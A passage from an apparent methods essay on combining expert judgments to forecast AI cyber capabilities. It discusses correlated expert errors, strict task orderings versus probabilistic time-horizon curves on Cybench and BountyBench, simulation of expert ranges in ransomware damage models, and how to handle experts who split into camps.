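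For exam questions, a judge might typically be off by 20 percentage points. If five judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average error is 400 × (0.5 + 0.1) = 240, so the average is typically off by 15.5 points. If their errors were independent, the average would typically be off by only 8.9 points.

| Number of experts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
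| 2 | 14.1 | 15.5 | 17.3 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 12.0 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 10.6 | 14.8 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 9.8 | 14.5 |
| No limit | 0 | 8.9 | 14.1 |

If experts' errors correlate at 0.5, averaging more of their judgments cannot bring the error below 14.1 points. Two experts whose errors correlate at 0.2 do as well as five whose errors correlate at 0.5. A forecaster with money for a few more experts should therefore look for people with different training or a different employer.

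To estimate ρ, the forecaster has to correlate the experts' errors on seed tasks. Correlating their estimates won't work, because good experts give similar estimates simply by being right.

Correlation between experts' errors also affects how much to correct their judgments using seed tasks. Suppose each of five experts' judgments correlates 0.5 with real difficulty. Their average correlates 0.79 with real difficulty if their errors are independent, and 0.60 if the errors correlate at 0.5. A forecaster who shrinks each expert's judgments before averaging them will usually shrink them too much. It is better to average first, measure how well the average correlates with real difficulty on the seed tasks, and shrink once.

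### Connecting the ordering to what systems can do

The simplest way to use an ordering of tasks by difficulty is to assume that a system solves every task up to some point in it and none beyond. Murray and colleagues make this assumption in their risk models and tell experts to count a task as solved if the system succeeds more than nine times in ten.

The assumption of a strict ordering makes the experts' work manageable because it reduces the possible combinations of successes and failures on 40 tasks from about a trillion to 41. The forecaster then has to decide which of those 41 applies to a real system.

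In their December 2025 cyber-risk paper, Murray and colleagues did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5, then one of the best systems. It had solved 55% of 37 Cybench tasks, or about 20. The full set has 42 tasks, and they assumed it would have failed the other five, which gives 20/42, or 48%. They then ordered the tasks by first solve time and treated the system as able to solve the first 48%. The 20th task took the fastest human team 45 minutes.

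The experts had made estimates only for the tasks at positions 3, 11, 24, 34 and 38, so the model rounded a system placed at 45 minutes down to position 11, a task with a first solve time of 11 minutes. Interpolating between the experts' estimates for positions 11 and 24 would have avoided most of this large drop.

Murray and colleagues tried two other conversions. One counted only the group of tasks with first solve times under 21 minutes, where the system succeeded about 99% of the time. The other also counted the first half of the middle group, because the system's success rate in that group was 50%. After rounding down to a task the human experts had rated, all three methods gave position 11. Any result from position 11 to 23 would have rounded to the same task, though Murray and colleagues take the agreement as a sign of consistency.

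The same figures show that the strict assumption is false. The system solved 14% of the tasks with first solve times over 90 minutes but failed half of those between 21 and 90 minutes.

The assumption does much worse on BountyBench, where a language model ranked the tasks by difficulty. Among systems with published results for each task, the best had solved five of the 47 tasks, at positions 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. Murray and colleagues added up these positions to get 113, then looked for the longest run of tasks from the start of the list whose positions add up to no more than that. The first 14 positions add up to 105 and the first 15 to 120, so they treated the system as able to solve the first 14 tasks, although it had solved only two of them.

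The average position of the five solved tasks is 22.6, and five tasks picked at random would average 24, so the ranking shows no sign of predicting which tasks this system solves. Five successes are too few to dismiss the ranking, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that systems may not pass tasks in the same order.

A probabilistic curve like METR's time-horizon formula fits such results better, because it gives every task some chance of success. The formula's simplest form gives a system with a 45-minute horizon an 87% chance of success on a 7-minute task, 50% on a 45-minute task and 16% on a 4-hour task. The last two figures are close to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% and 14% on the middle and hard groups, but the first is too low for the easy group.

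The two approaches also give different forecasts for a given date. Take the task with a corrected estimate of 15 hours and an 80% range of about 4 to 51 hours. Suppose the best system's horizon is 2 hours today and doubles every 6 months. The table shows the chance that the best system solves the task in a single attempt.

| Months from now | Horizon | Strict ordering, task takes exactly 15 hours | Strict ordering, length uncertain | Curve, length uncertain |
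|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 hours | 0% | 2% | 15% |
| 12 | 8 hours | 0% | 25% | 37% |
| 24 | 32 hours | 100% | 79% | 65% |
| 36 | 128 hours | 100% | 99% | 86% |

All three versions put the 50% point at about 17 months, but the strict ones make the probability of success too low before that point and too high after it. Uncertainty about the doubling time would flatten the forecasts further.

The success rate required to count a task as "solved" can affect the forecast more than any of these factors. If the task takes exactly 15 hours, the curve puts the system at a 50% success rate after 17 months and at 90%, the rate Murray and colleagues ask experts to imagine, after about 36 months.

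### Carrying experts' ranges through a model

Many forecasts depend on several uncertain quantities. In SaferAI's cyber-risk models, the expected yearly damage is the number of attackers, times the number of attacks each one makes, times the chance that an attack succeeds, times the damage per success. The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the chances of succeeding at each of several steps. Multiplying the experts' best guesses would give a single figure with no indication of how far off it might be.

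Murray and colleagues instead turn each expert's best guess and range into a probability distribution. For probabilities they use the beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of attackers they use a related curve called PERT, whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

If a fitted curve runs from 50 to 450 attackers with a best guess of 100, its mean is 150. The mean is higher than the best guess because the range extends much further above it than below.

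The computer then simulates the model many times. In each run it picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and calculates the damage. The results of all the runs form the forecast. This is equivalent to a linear pool that gives equal weight to each expert's whole forecast, instead of pooling their answers on each factor separately.

Using one expert's estimates throughout each run matters because experts who are optimistic about one step tend to be optimistic about the others. Suppose an attack has five steps, and one expert gives each step a 90% chance of success while another gives each 50%. The attack's overall chance of success is 59% by the first expert's estimates and 3% by the second's, which average 31%. Averaging the two experts' estimates at each step first gives 70% per step and only 17% overall.

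The simulation still leaves out some connections between factors. Murray and colleagues note that more criminals might attempt attacks if success became more likely, but they don't model this. A low draw for one factor can then offset a high draw for another when in reality the two would rise together, which makes the range of total damage too narrow.

The simulation also leaves out uncertainty about the ordering. Murray and colleagues put all of a system's probability on one task, although the model could spread it over several positions on the benchmark. A forecaster could use a probabilistic curve here, but would also have to ask experts about systems that solve some hard tasks and fail some easy ones.

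In the ransomware model, the mean of the human experts' forecast was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated values because a small share of runs had very high damage. A report that gives only the mean of such a forecast mostly describes those runs.

### One average or two forecasts?

Experts sometimes split into two groups with distinct views, as they did at the workshop over whether skill at competition problems carries over to real attacks. The forecaster can average the two views or make a separate forecast under each.

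Suppose one group of experts thinks a task takes 10 hours and another thinks it takes 1,000, because they disagree about whether a known method works. With a 2-hour horizon that doubles every 6 months, AI systems would have an even chance of solving the task after 14 months on the first view and after 54 on the second. The geometric mean of the two estimates is 100 hours, which gives 34 months. Neither group expects that date, and if either is right, a company that plans for it will be 20 months early or late.

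There are still good arguments for a single number. A decision maker often has to choose one budget or one deadline, and if she is given two forecasts without probabilities, she may pick the one that suits her. The number of forecasts also grows quickly, since three separate disputes with two sides each make eight combinations. And if the experts differ only because of random error, averaging is clearly right, because splitting them into camps would treat noise as real disagreement.

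When the disagreement is real, the forecaster can still get a single number by making a forecast from each view and averaging the results. On METR's curve, the chance of a solution in one attempt after 14 months is 50% on the first view and 1% on the second, which average 26%. Averaging the hours before forecasting gives only 9%, which would badly mislead someone who needs to prepare for an early solution.

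The forecaster also has to decide how much weight to give each view. Counting the experts on each side is a poor method, because the count depends on whom she invited and who talked to whom. She could start with equal weights and show how the forecast changes when one view gets, say, 25% or 75% of the weight. If the decision is the same throughout that range, she doesn't need to settle the dispute.

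Keeping the forecasts separate makes it possible to learn which view is right. After 24 months, the best system would have a 32-hour horizon. Its chance of solving the task in one attempt would be 76% under the first view and 3% under the second. If both views start with equal weight, a success would raise the first view's probability to 96%, and a failure would lower it to 20%.
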